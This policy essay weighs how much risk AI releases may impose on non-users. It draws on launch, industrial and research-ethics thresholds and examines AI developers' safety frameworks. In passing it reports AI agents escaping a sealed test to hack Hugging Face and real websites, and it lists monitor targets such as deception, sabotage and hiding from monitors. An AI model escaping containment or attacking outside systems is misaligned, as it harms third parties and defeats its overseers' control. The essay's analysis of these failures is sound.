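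An extra rule for disasters requires the operator to be able to abort the flight, to demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough, or to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator does not control. The casualty figure is calculated as if the failure has already happened, so an operator cannot meet the limit by arguing that failure is unlikely.

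### Workers and neighbours in Britain

The HSE regulates risks from work in Britain, including risks to people who live near a factory. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts those risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death is generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed to it for the good of society as a whole. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

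Between those figures, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applied this rule to sites where major chemical accidents could happen. An operator above the limit had to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". Below the limit, it had to adopt any reasonable safety measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion to multiply this value by at most 10 when judging whether a cost was grossly disproportionate. At that maximum, an operator just below the limit would have to spend up to about £16.5 million per death prevented.

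The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, and the FAA uses the same ratio between the general public and people at neighbouring launch sites. This ratio is far below Starr's factor of 1,000. It is also not quite the same as the weight k, because a stricter cap gives no extra weight to deaths of people whose risk is already below it.

The HSE calls its numbers guidelines and admits they "rarely bite". Most British industries do much better than the limits require, and public concern often makes a risk unacceptable well before it reaches them. A risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable because it falls unfairly on children or old people, or because the total across the population is too high.

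The HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. The limit is based on a political judgement about one place, the group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the danger was just tolerable. The HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

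The withdrawn guidance extended this limit to other accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident that kills N or more people could then happen at most 0.01 ÷ N times a year. For ten million deaths, that is once in a billion years. In the earlier example of an AI-assisted attack on that scale, cost-benefit analysis allowed a yearly chance of about 1 in 540,000, which is more than 1,800 times as high. Nobody at the HSE proposed extending the limit that far, but the comparison shows how much the permitted risk depends on the kind of rule a regulator picks.

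### Bystanders in medical research

A volunteer who agrees to be infected with a disease for a study cannot consent on behalf of the people they might then infect. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* points out that US federal research rules mention only a duty to minimise risks to research subjects. Ethicists disagree about whether review boards, the committees that approve studies, should consider risks to anyone else.

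One argument against having research ethics boards consider risks to bystanders is that the boards exist to protect the people researchers recruit and experiment on. Public health agencies and ordinary law already deal with risks to everyone else, and probably have more relevant expertise. The opposing argument is that researchers have a duty not to cause harm, so boards should address risks to bystanders whenever they can identify and prevent them. This seems right where no other body examines the plan before the study begins, because a public health agency can't prevent an infection it hears about afterwards.

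Researchers wanted to test vaccines against Zika, a virus that can damage a fetus, by deliberately infecting volunteers. According to *Back to WHAT?*, a review committee at the US National Institutes of Health decided against the study partly because of uncertain risks to bystanders, including fetuses and the volunteers' sexual contacts. The committee was also unsure how long people would need protection and how valuable the results would be. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* suggests that riskier studies of this kind could be useful once researchers have exhausted other possibilities. A large enough benefit might therefore change the decision, but the committee had no formula for deciding how large it would need to be.

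*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes proposals to ask at-risk bystanders or local communities for consent before a study starts. Researchers can instead isolate participants until they are no longer contagious, which can reduce the risk to outsiders to almost nothing but is hard on the participants. AI developers do something similar when they test agents in sealed environments. OpenAI's agents broke out of one such test and hacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

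Definitions can exclude bystanders too. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* discusses studies in which participants carry cameras, microphones or location trackers. The rules do not count other people recorded by these devices as "human subjects", so a review board may not consider their rights. One participant worried that a tracker could create legal risks for undocumented people travelling with whoever carried it. The job candidate is in a similar position when a company's process protects only its users.

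### A launch-style limit for 100 million people

If a regulator applied the FAA's collective limit to an AI system that exposed 100 million people to some risk of death or serious injury, the average person's risk could be at most 1 in a trillion (0.0001 ÷ 100 million = 10⁻¹²). The individual limit of 1 in a million would, by itself, allow 100 casualties.

A rocket launch is over quickly, but an AI system may run for years, so the regulator also has to decide what counts as the equivalent of one launch for an AI system.

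| What counts as one launch | Casualties allowed per year | Average yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| A year of operation | 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years | 1 in a trillion |
| A day of operation | 0.0365, or one in 27 years | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| An hour of operation | 0.876, or one in about 14 months | 1 in 114 million |

The route planner that kills 20 pedestrians a year exceeds the limit in every row, by more than twentyfold even in the most generous one. Yet if the risk is spread evenly across 100 million pedestrians, each person's yearly risk of being killed is 1 in 5 million, which is well inside the HSE's broadly acceptable band. The HSE could still object to the total number of deaths, but its limits on individual risk would not stop the release.

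The HSE puts the individual risk of death from electricity at around 1 in a million a year and notes that electricity prevents many more deaths than it causes. For 100 million people, that risk comes to about 100 deaths a year, a million times what the FAA's launch limit would allow if a year of operation counted as one launch. A regulator that applied the launch limit to every widely used technology would therefore have to ban electricity.

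The FAA can set such a strict limit because few rockets fly and operators can send them over empty sea. The people under the flight path also usually gain little from any one launch. A similar limit would suit AI abilities that few users need and that could hurt a great many people, such as the ability to break into hospital software without help. It suits everyday uses less well, because many of the people exposed may also benefit and developers have no similar way to keep the risk away from people.

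Even for the most dangerous abilities, nobody could check compliance by testing, because the chance of an attack that kills ten million people would have to be below 1 in 100 billion per release.

### Limits on risks that nobody can measure well

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the leading proposal for numerical limits on AI, defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold could require that a system raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. In US aviation, by comparison, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

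Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A limit also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently and leaves engineers free to find better safeguards than the ones they first thought of. Whoever sets the limit can still consider benefits, but mostly when choosing it, as with rockets, rather than again at every launch.

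The main objection is that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too unreliable to compare with any limit. A made-up probability can make a decision look more rigorous than it is, and a company that needs a low number has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system.

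For example, suppose a regulator allows a release to add at most 0.0001 successful attacks on hospitals a year. Analysts estimate that 50 criminal groups would like to carry one out, that 10% of them would try to use the model, and that safeguards would fail to stop 1% of those. If s is the amount by which the model raises an unblocked group's chance of success, the limit requires

50 × 10% × 1% × s ≤ 0.0001

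so s can be at most 0.2 percentage points. That becomes the capability threshold. The developer can then run the model without safeguards against simulated hospital networks and see how often it succeeds. If groups almost never succeed without AI, about 1,500 failed attempts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, at least in simulation.

The threshold still depends on guesses. If there are really 500 such groups, it is ten times too lax, and testing the model will not reveal the error. But people can see each guess and argue about it separately, before anyone knows whether the model will pass. A policing agency may know a good deal about the number of groups even if it knows nothing about AI.

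Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but a company that may set its limit aside loses much of the protection against wishful thinking that was a reason to have one. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so, and in Britain ministers decided how much risk people near Canvey Island should have to tolerate.

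Policy has moved somewhat towards numerical limits since 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and most have since defined theirs by capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define tiers of risk by capability and lets them add risk estimates.

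A rough estimate may be enough to show that a release exceeds a risk limit. In a newer study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over about five years, or roughly 5% a year. If one release accounts for only 1% of that danger, and only one such catastrophe in 1,000 kills a million people, the yearly chance of the release causing a million deaths is about 1 in 2 million. The HSE's limit, extrapolated to a million deaths, would allow 1 in 100 million. The release would therefore exceed the limit even if the experts' figure were almost 50 times too high.

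A rough estimate can show that a release exceeds a strict limit, but it can rarely show that a release is within one. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than the exact limit. If developers must prove compliance, as tobacco companies must prove a benefit to public health, very few of the most capable models will pass. If regulators must prove a violation, a developer can defend almost any release by disputing the estimates.

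The launch rules suggest a way to make such limits more workable. They require an operator's analysis to be at least as pessimistic as the record of past accidents. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to account for the attack on Hugging Face before assuming that its test environments are secure.

The other idea is to limit the harm that follows a failure, so nobody has to estimate how often failures happen. A developer would assume that someone has already bypassed the safeguards, then show how much damage that person could do before the developer noticed and cut off access. This still requires a difficult estimate, but the developer can rehearse the scenario and time its own response. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, cannot cut off access, so it would have to show that the model is harmless enough without any safeguards.

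Doubts about estimating catastrophes shouldn't stop regulators from limiting common harms. Ziosi and colleagues complain that capability thresholds miss harms like a shortlist wrongly showing that an applicant has a conviction. That problem is fairly simple to address, because an agency can count those errors. In the earlier example, people who share a name with a convicted criminal had a 6% chance each year of wrongly losing an interview. A regulator could cap that risk and check it against a sample of real shortlists.

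## Choosing what a release is compared with

A regulator that counts wrongly rejected candidates also needs a baseline for that count. Suppose an AI screening tool wrongly denies 600 candidates an interview each year. Whether that makes it unsafe depends on what would happen without it. The table gives four possible baselines, with invented figures for the alternatives.

| Baseline | Candidates harmed in a full year | Effect of the release | What the comparison assumes about non-users |
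|---|---|---|---|
| No release, and nothing takes the tool's place | 0 | 600 more | They can object to every harm the tool does |
| A release six months later, with a check on criminal records | 200 | 400 more | The developer owes them precautions it could take |
| A rival's tool that is already on sale | 580 | 20 more | They cannot object to harm they would have suffered anyway |
| Recruiters reading every application | 900 | 300 fewer | They already have to put up with human error, and AI errors are no worse |

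Comparing the tool with nothing gives its absolute risk, which is all the risk it poses regardless of other systems. This is a good way to list everything that could go wrong, but it does not predict what would happen if the developer did not release the tool, because agencies would still have to fill jobs somehow. Comparing it with the rival's tool gives its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what already exists.

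The tool looks best when compared with human recruiters, as a self-driving car may when compared with human drivers. Three hundred fewer errors are a real gain, but the release still transfers risk to people who share a name with a convicted criminal if they do worse under the tool than they did before.

The later, safer release is easy to leave out because nobody has built it yet. Waiting six months for it also does harm, because recruiters reading applications by hand would wrongly reject 450 candidates in that time, while the tool would wrongly reject 300. The safer version would then save 400 candidates a year, making up for the extra 150 rejections within five months. But waiting is better only if a developer that launched now would be slow to add the check. If the developer would add it in six months either way, waiting harms 150 more people with no later benefit.

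### The marginal-risk argument

For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into hospital software, the argument from marginal risk runs like this:

1. Other developers offer the same ability, or soon will.
2. Anyone who would misuse this model would use one of theirs instead.
3. So withholding this model would protect no non-users.
4. Withholding it would deprive its users of real benefits.
5. So the developer should release it.

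The first two steps are often only partly true. Two models with similar test scores can differ in price, in reliability and in how closely the developer watches its users. Suppose 100 criminal groups could attack hospitals with the new model, and 80 of them could do it just as well with a rival's. Withholding the new model would stop the other 20. And if the rival's model is six months from release, withholding the new one would give hospitals six months to fix their software.

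A release can also make rivals' models arrive sooner, in which case the developer can't assume those models would have arrived at the same time without it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, lists several ways this happens. Other companies train models on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude and use Claude in their own AI research. Anthropic's findings spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind.

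Comparing a release with what is already available also raises a moral objection. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just announced a murder cannot excuse the sale by saying that the shop next door sells knives too. The developer can reply that it is more like a shopkeeper who sells knives to the general public, mostly for cooking. Closing that shop would inconvenience many cooks and might not stop any murders. This is a fair reply for a model with many ordinary uses, but it doesn't excuse selling to the customer who announced the murder, or leaving out a safeguard that would have stopped that sale.

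### How the argument entered company policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the example of a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in 2024, was broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation in that case.

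OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase existing dangers of this kind, and one with "Critical" capability could create new kinds. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

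- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium" risk. The clause is narrower, because it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but not abandon them. It requires them to stay stronger than the rival's, but that could still permit a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempted misuse and the rival's stop 50%. If OpenAI cut its own to 60%, it would still be ahead, but 40 times as many attempts would get through. Whether the clause allowed this would depend on whether OpenAI judged that overall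 risk had meaningfully increased, and it could argue that the people misusing its model would otherwise have used the rival's.

The framework also uses a fixed baseline. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Models that other companies have released since then do not affect this classification. OpenAI considers them only when deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026, while the Preparedness Framework was still in use, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet Californian and European rules. Under this second framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough. How much this apparently absolute limit protects non-users depends on whether OpenAI takes rivals'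 models into account when deciding what is acceptable.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It also drops language from earlier versions that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

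Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division and sets rules for using the marginal-risk argument. They apply if Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively low. It must then:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors;
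- explain how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- describe any benefits of continuing;
- report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

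The policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is questionable, because the other developers could avoid those risks even if Anthropic cannot make them do so.

### Ten small additions

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country is 1%. Ten developers then each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance.

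| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase relative to the risk before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 20% |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Tenth | 2.8% | 3.0% | 7% |

Suppose an attack that would kill 1,000 patients has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each of ten AI releases adds 0.2 percentage points. The risk triples, although no single release raises it by more than a fifth. Each release causes two expected deaths a year, so the tenth is as deadly as the first. But compared with the risk that already exists, the tenth looks only about a third as bad, because the earlier releases have raised that risk. A release therefore passes this comparison more easily when the existing risk is higher.

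A rule based on this comparison would have strange results. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that raises the existing risk by more than 10%. If everyone obeys, nobody releases a model and the risk stays at 1%. But if five developers ignore the rule, the risk reaches 2% and the sixth developer can legally release the same kind of model. A looser limit of 20% would let later developers impose larger risks than earlier ones. If all ten developers used their full allowance, the risk would reach 6.2%, and the tenth release alone would add about 1 percentage point, as much as the original risk.

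Reporting the addition in percentage points prevents this distortion, as does measuring every release against a fixed date, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology. Neither method stops small additions from piling up, so the total also needs a limit. If 2% is the most a society will accept, there is room for five releases that each add 0.2 points, or ten that each add 0.1, and someone has to decide how to divide it.

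A developer can also ask what would happen if every developer behaved as it does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used "absolute" risk to mean the risk the industry would impose if all developers had similar models and practices. In the example, the first developer would have to consider a rise to 3% instead of 1.2% if it expected nine others to follow.

So far, each model has added its own risk, but models can also substitute for one another. If attackers need only one capable model, the first release might add the full 2 percentage points and the other nine might add nothing. Removing any one of the ten would then leave the risk at 3%. Every developer could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would protect nobody, even though withdrawing all ten would cut the risk by two-thirds.

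### Whether a careful developer should pause alone

Anthropic defends its change of policy by appealing to a collective action problem, a situation that nobody can improve alone but everybody could improve together. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

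The defence could be right. If pausing avoided 0.2 points of risk, but losing a careful developer's influence made the rest of the industry 0.3 points more dangerous, the pause would leave hospital patients worse off. In its February report, Anthropic gave examples of this influence, including published methods for resisting jailbreaks and support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. It also judged its current risks to be low, and noted that if they rose, it might have to rely more on its argument for the benefits of staying at the frontier.

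But nobody has measured the 0.3, and a company that would lose money by pausing has a strong incentive to overestimate it. Mowshowitz sees both sides of the argument but thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about it. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the same defence, even if its rivals all believe the same about themselves.

The defence also works better for accidents than for crime. A careful developer can reduce accidents by winning customers from a careless one, but criminals will tend to choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Staying at the frontier also does not require releasing every model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intends to use only internally. The company still needs products to sell, but that need does not justify any particular release.

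Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real, but their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have led others to act, whereas a report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release would attract less attention. In their view, other companies might weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reports. They add that Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong regulation if it believes that nothing else can solve the problem.

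Williams and Freund's view became more positive when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and fallen behind. It could also have kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, dropping the commitment and explaining why, partly because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. They also credit the company for keeping its existing safeguards and publishing more about models it uses internally.

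The case for honesty is persuasive, but honesty helps non-users only if someone acts on what the company admits. The new rules also tempt Anthropic to judge the industry's absolute risk to be low, because Anthropic makes that judgement itself and would then not have to make the four extra disclosures.

The better answer to a collective action problem is a promise to be careful if others are. Anthropic makes two such promises about highly capable models, which it defines roughly as models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and even one competitor with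 such models can't make that argument. In such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### What a patient could say to the tenth developer

Suppose a developer releases a model when nine others are already available. An attacker uses the new model to shut down a hospital, and a patient is permanently injured. The developer says the attacker could have used any of the other nine.

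The claim that the attacker would have harmed the victim anyway, using another model, may be false. Perhaps the other models were less reliable, or their developers would have caught the attacker. In that case, withholding the tenth model would have spared her, and she has the same complaint as anyone injured by a risk they did not choose. The developer relied on the claim when it released the model, so it should have to produce the evidence for it.

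She can also object to the risk itself. If each release added 0.2 percentage points, the tenth endangered her as much as the first, and she has as much right to object to it. If 2% was the most that society would accept, her objection to the tenth is even stronger, because the risk had already passed that limit.

If the reply is true, she can't claim that withholding the model would have saved her. But she can still object on contractualist grounds to the principle the developer acted on. If every developer may release whatever its rivals have released, her risk triples. If all ten had to use stronger safeguards, each would bear some extra cost and lose some customers. She can reasonably reject the developer's principle if those costs are much smaller than the danger to her.

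The developer can fairly answer that it had no power to impose the stricter principle on the other nine. That is a good excuse for failing to stop them, but not for omitting a safeguard it could have afforded or for lobbying against a law that would have bound all ten. And if the developer told the public only that its model added 7% to the existing risk, she can complain that it left out the 3%.

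## What AI developers' risk assessments count

A developer can warn the public only about risks it has looked for. The frameworks that developers apply to their most capable models deal almost entirely with disasters, and most of the people who would die in those disasters are non-users. An engineered virus or an attack that shuts down a hospital can kill people who have no account with any developer. These frameworks therefore protect non-users at least as much as customers. But they leave out people who are harmed one at a time, like the job candidate with the false conviction.

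### How large a harm has to be

| Framework | Harms it covers | How large they must be | How benefits enter | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate step | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
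| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident | No separate step | As above, with an Irish board overseeing risk for the EU |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | "The most severe potential harms", with no number | Anthropic must explain why they justify the risks | The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy |

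None of these frameworks separates users from non-users when counting victims. Each death counts equally, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Companies leave out harms to non-users earlier, when they decide which harms are large enough to assess.

If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's newer bar is 40 times lower than its older one for deaths and 200 times lower for financial losses. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed its mind about which harms matter most, since OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document.

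The lower figures come from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's version includes deaths but doesn't mention serious injuries. An attack that killed 40 patients and left 200 with brain damage would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI would probably assess such an attack anyway, because its figure is only an example of severe harm and it promises in the same document to follow California's definition.

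The lower bar has done little to change what triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI's newer framework sorts models into three tiers. For hacking and biological weapons, the top two repeat the older framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word. A model reaches the middle tier for hacking when it can, for example, automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A poorly defended hospital is an easier target, and a model in the bottom tier may already give material help with known methods of attack. So a model could contribute to 60 deaths, which is above the bar, without crossing a capability threshold. The tests would miss this risk, though OpenAI's broader judgement about each model might catch it.

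The words "single incident" exclude even more harm. The route planner that kills 20 pedestrians a year would kill 2,000 in a century without coming near either threshold, because each crash is a separate incident. A fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million pensioners would cost them twice California's $1 billion threshold, but each theft would also be a separate incident.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

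- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm is severe;
- nobody could cause it on the same scale, or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

The false conviction fails on severity alone. Persuasion failed too, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025, arguing that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. A version of it returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. The EU's code of practice names this risk, so OpenAI seems to be counting harm to voters again because of the law. Voters have not gained much yet, because OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks in its newer framework but is still working out how to assess this one, and expects to rely mostly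 on monitoring after release.

Other developers' 2025 frameworks are similar. Google DeepMind's September framework covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. It sets capability levels rather than a death toll, and an internal body must find the safety case adequate before release. Meta's February framework starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August framework set the bar at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. That makes it hard for outsiders to know who could stop a release.

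High risk thresholds can still protect people. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. When a model reaches that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release for this reason. OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous, which is the right approach when the people at risk cannot protect themselves.

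### What the laws require

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own risk thresholds, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer that accurately describes a high risk and follows its own framework can still release the model.

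The law also counts a disaster only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital may not meet the last condition if a criminal directs the model through each stage. OpenAI's cyber category is broader because it includes helping human attackers.

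New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had first passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which meant dropping the ban that would have limited the risk to non-users.

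The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of risk. It defines a systemic risk as one that stems from the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely, including through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must assess the four risks in OpenAI's newer framework and look for others. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report on each model to the AI Office and normally bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

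A developer could read that definition as covering wrongful rejections spread over millions of job applications. So far, the two leading developers have stayed close to the four named risks. OpenAI's framework covers only those, and Anthropic lists much the same ones for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main policy.

Both laws set a lower threshold for reporting harm after an accident than for assessing risk beforehand, so a regulator may learn of a harm that no developer had to assess. Under the European code, a developer must report a single death linked to its model within 10 days. In California, a developer must report even one injury if it has lost control of the model.

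### Where the smaller harms go

Developers work on smaller harms mostly outside these frameworks. In February, Anthropic listed some of this work: its safeguards researchers study child safety, political bias, self-harm and users' delusions, while other teams track AI's effects on jobs and its use in cyberattacks. Its usage policy forbids many harmful uses. Elsewhere, Anthropic mentions studying discrimination and election integrity. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that its other safety measures address many harms below the framework's threshold.

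Anthropic concentrates on a few threats because analysing many more would spread its staff too thin, and because safeguards against the worst dangers often help with others. It chooses threats based on both how much damage they could do and how likely that damage is, and gives priority to those that come with little warning. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, because society can discover a fraud and respond to it but may not be able to recover from an engineered pandemic.

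The argument is weaker when nobody notices the smaller harm. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size. By that measure, a fraud certain to cost a million people $1,000 each year has an expected damage of $1 billion a year. A $200 billion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has an expected damage of $200 million a year. The fraud would rank first unless the assessment gave a lot of weight to warning and recovery, and victims who don't know AI was involved can't warn the developer.

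The approval process also protects people less against smaller harms. Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe any catastrophic risk that remains after its safeguards and state whether the benefits justify it, and named executives must sign off. The policy sets no such requirement for false accusations or fraud. A team may greatly reduce those harms, but nobody has to decide publicly that the remaining harm is acceptable.

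The model itself does some of the weighing. Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution, in the version published in January 2026, tells Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it would fall only on people who have consented to it. This last factor comes closer to the non-user's complaint than anything in the frameworks. The constitution also tells Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given request and choose the best policy for responding to all of them.

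OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. Minimising harm is one of them, but OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm limits that the company sets. In ordinary use, a model starts from what its user wants, and only the recruiter is there to tell it what she wants, not the candidate. A good model may still check a damaging claim before putting it in a shortlist. But it makes that choice one request at a time, and the document gives a candidate no way to find out how often models choose wrongly.

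Internal monitoring has a similar blind spot. Mowshowitz lists what Anthropic's monitors look for when its own staff use Claude:

- serious violations of the user's intent, or deceiving the user;
- weakening Anthropic's security or AI safety more broadly;
- sabotaging the assigned task;
- hiding from the monitors;
- contributing to one of eight routes to catastrophe.

An agent that does its task faithfully but overwrites a stranger's booking while doing it fits none of these well. This gap has mattered in practice. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an Anthropic test, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

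### The benefit side

Anthropic concluded in February that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company able to do "potentially beneficial activities". Most of these go beyond selling the model. Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. It develops safety methods and tries to make them cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It also advises governments and publishes what it learns about dangerous abilities.

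The company focused on benefits beyond those the industry as a whole would provide. That is stricter than counting everything its customers gain, because many of them would otherwise have used a rival's model.

Anthropic's account of the harms is too narrow for a societal test. It covers four threat models, along with a caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. A discount for a charity counts as a benefit, but a scam that takes someone's savings or a criminal's use of Claude to attack a hospital doesn't count as a harm, because none of the four models covers scams or ordinary hacking. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report still leaves hacking out of its main threats, though he understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic assesses these attacks in its compliance framework, but not in the document in which it decides whether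 the benefits are worth the risks.

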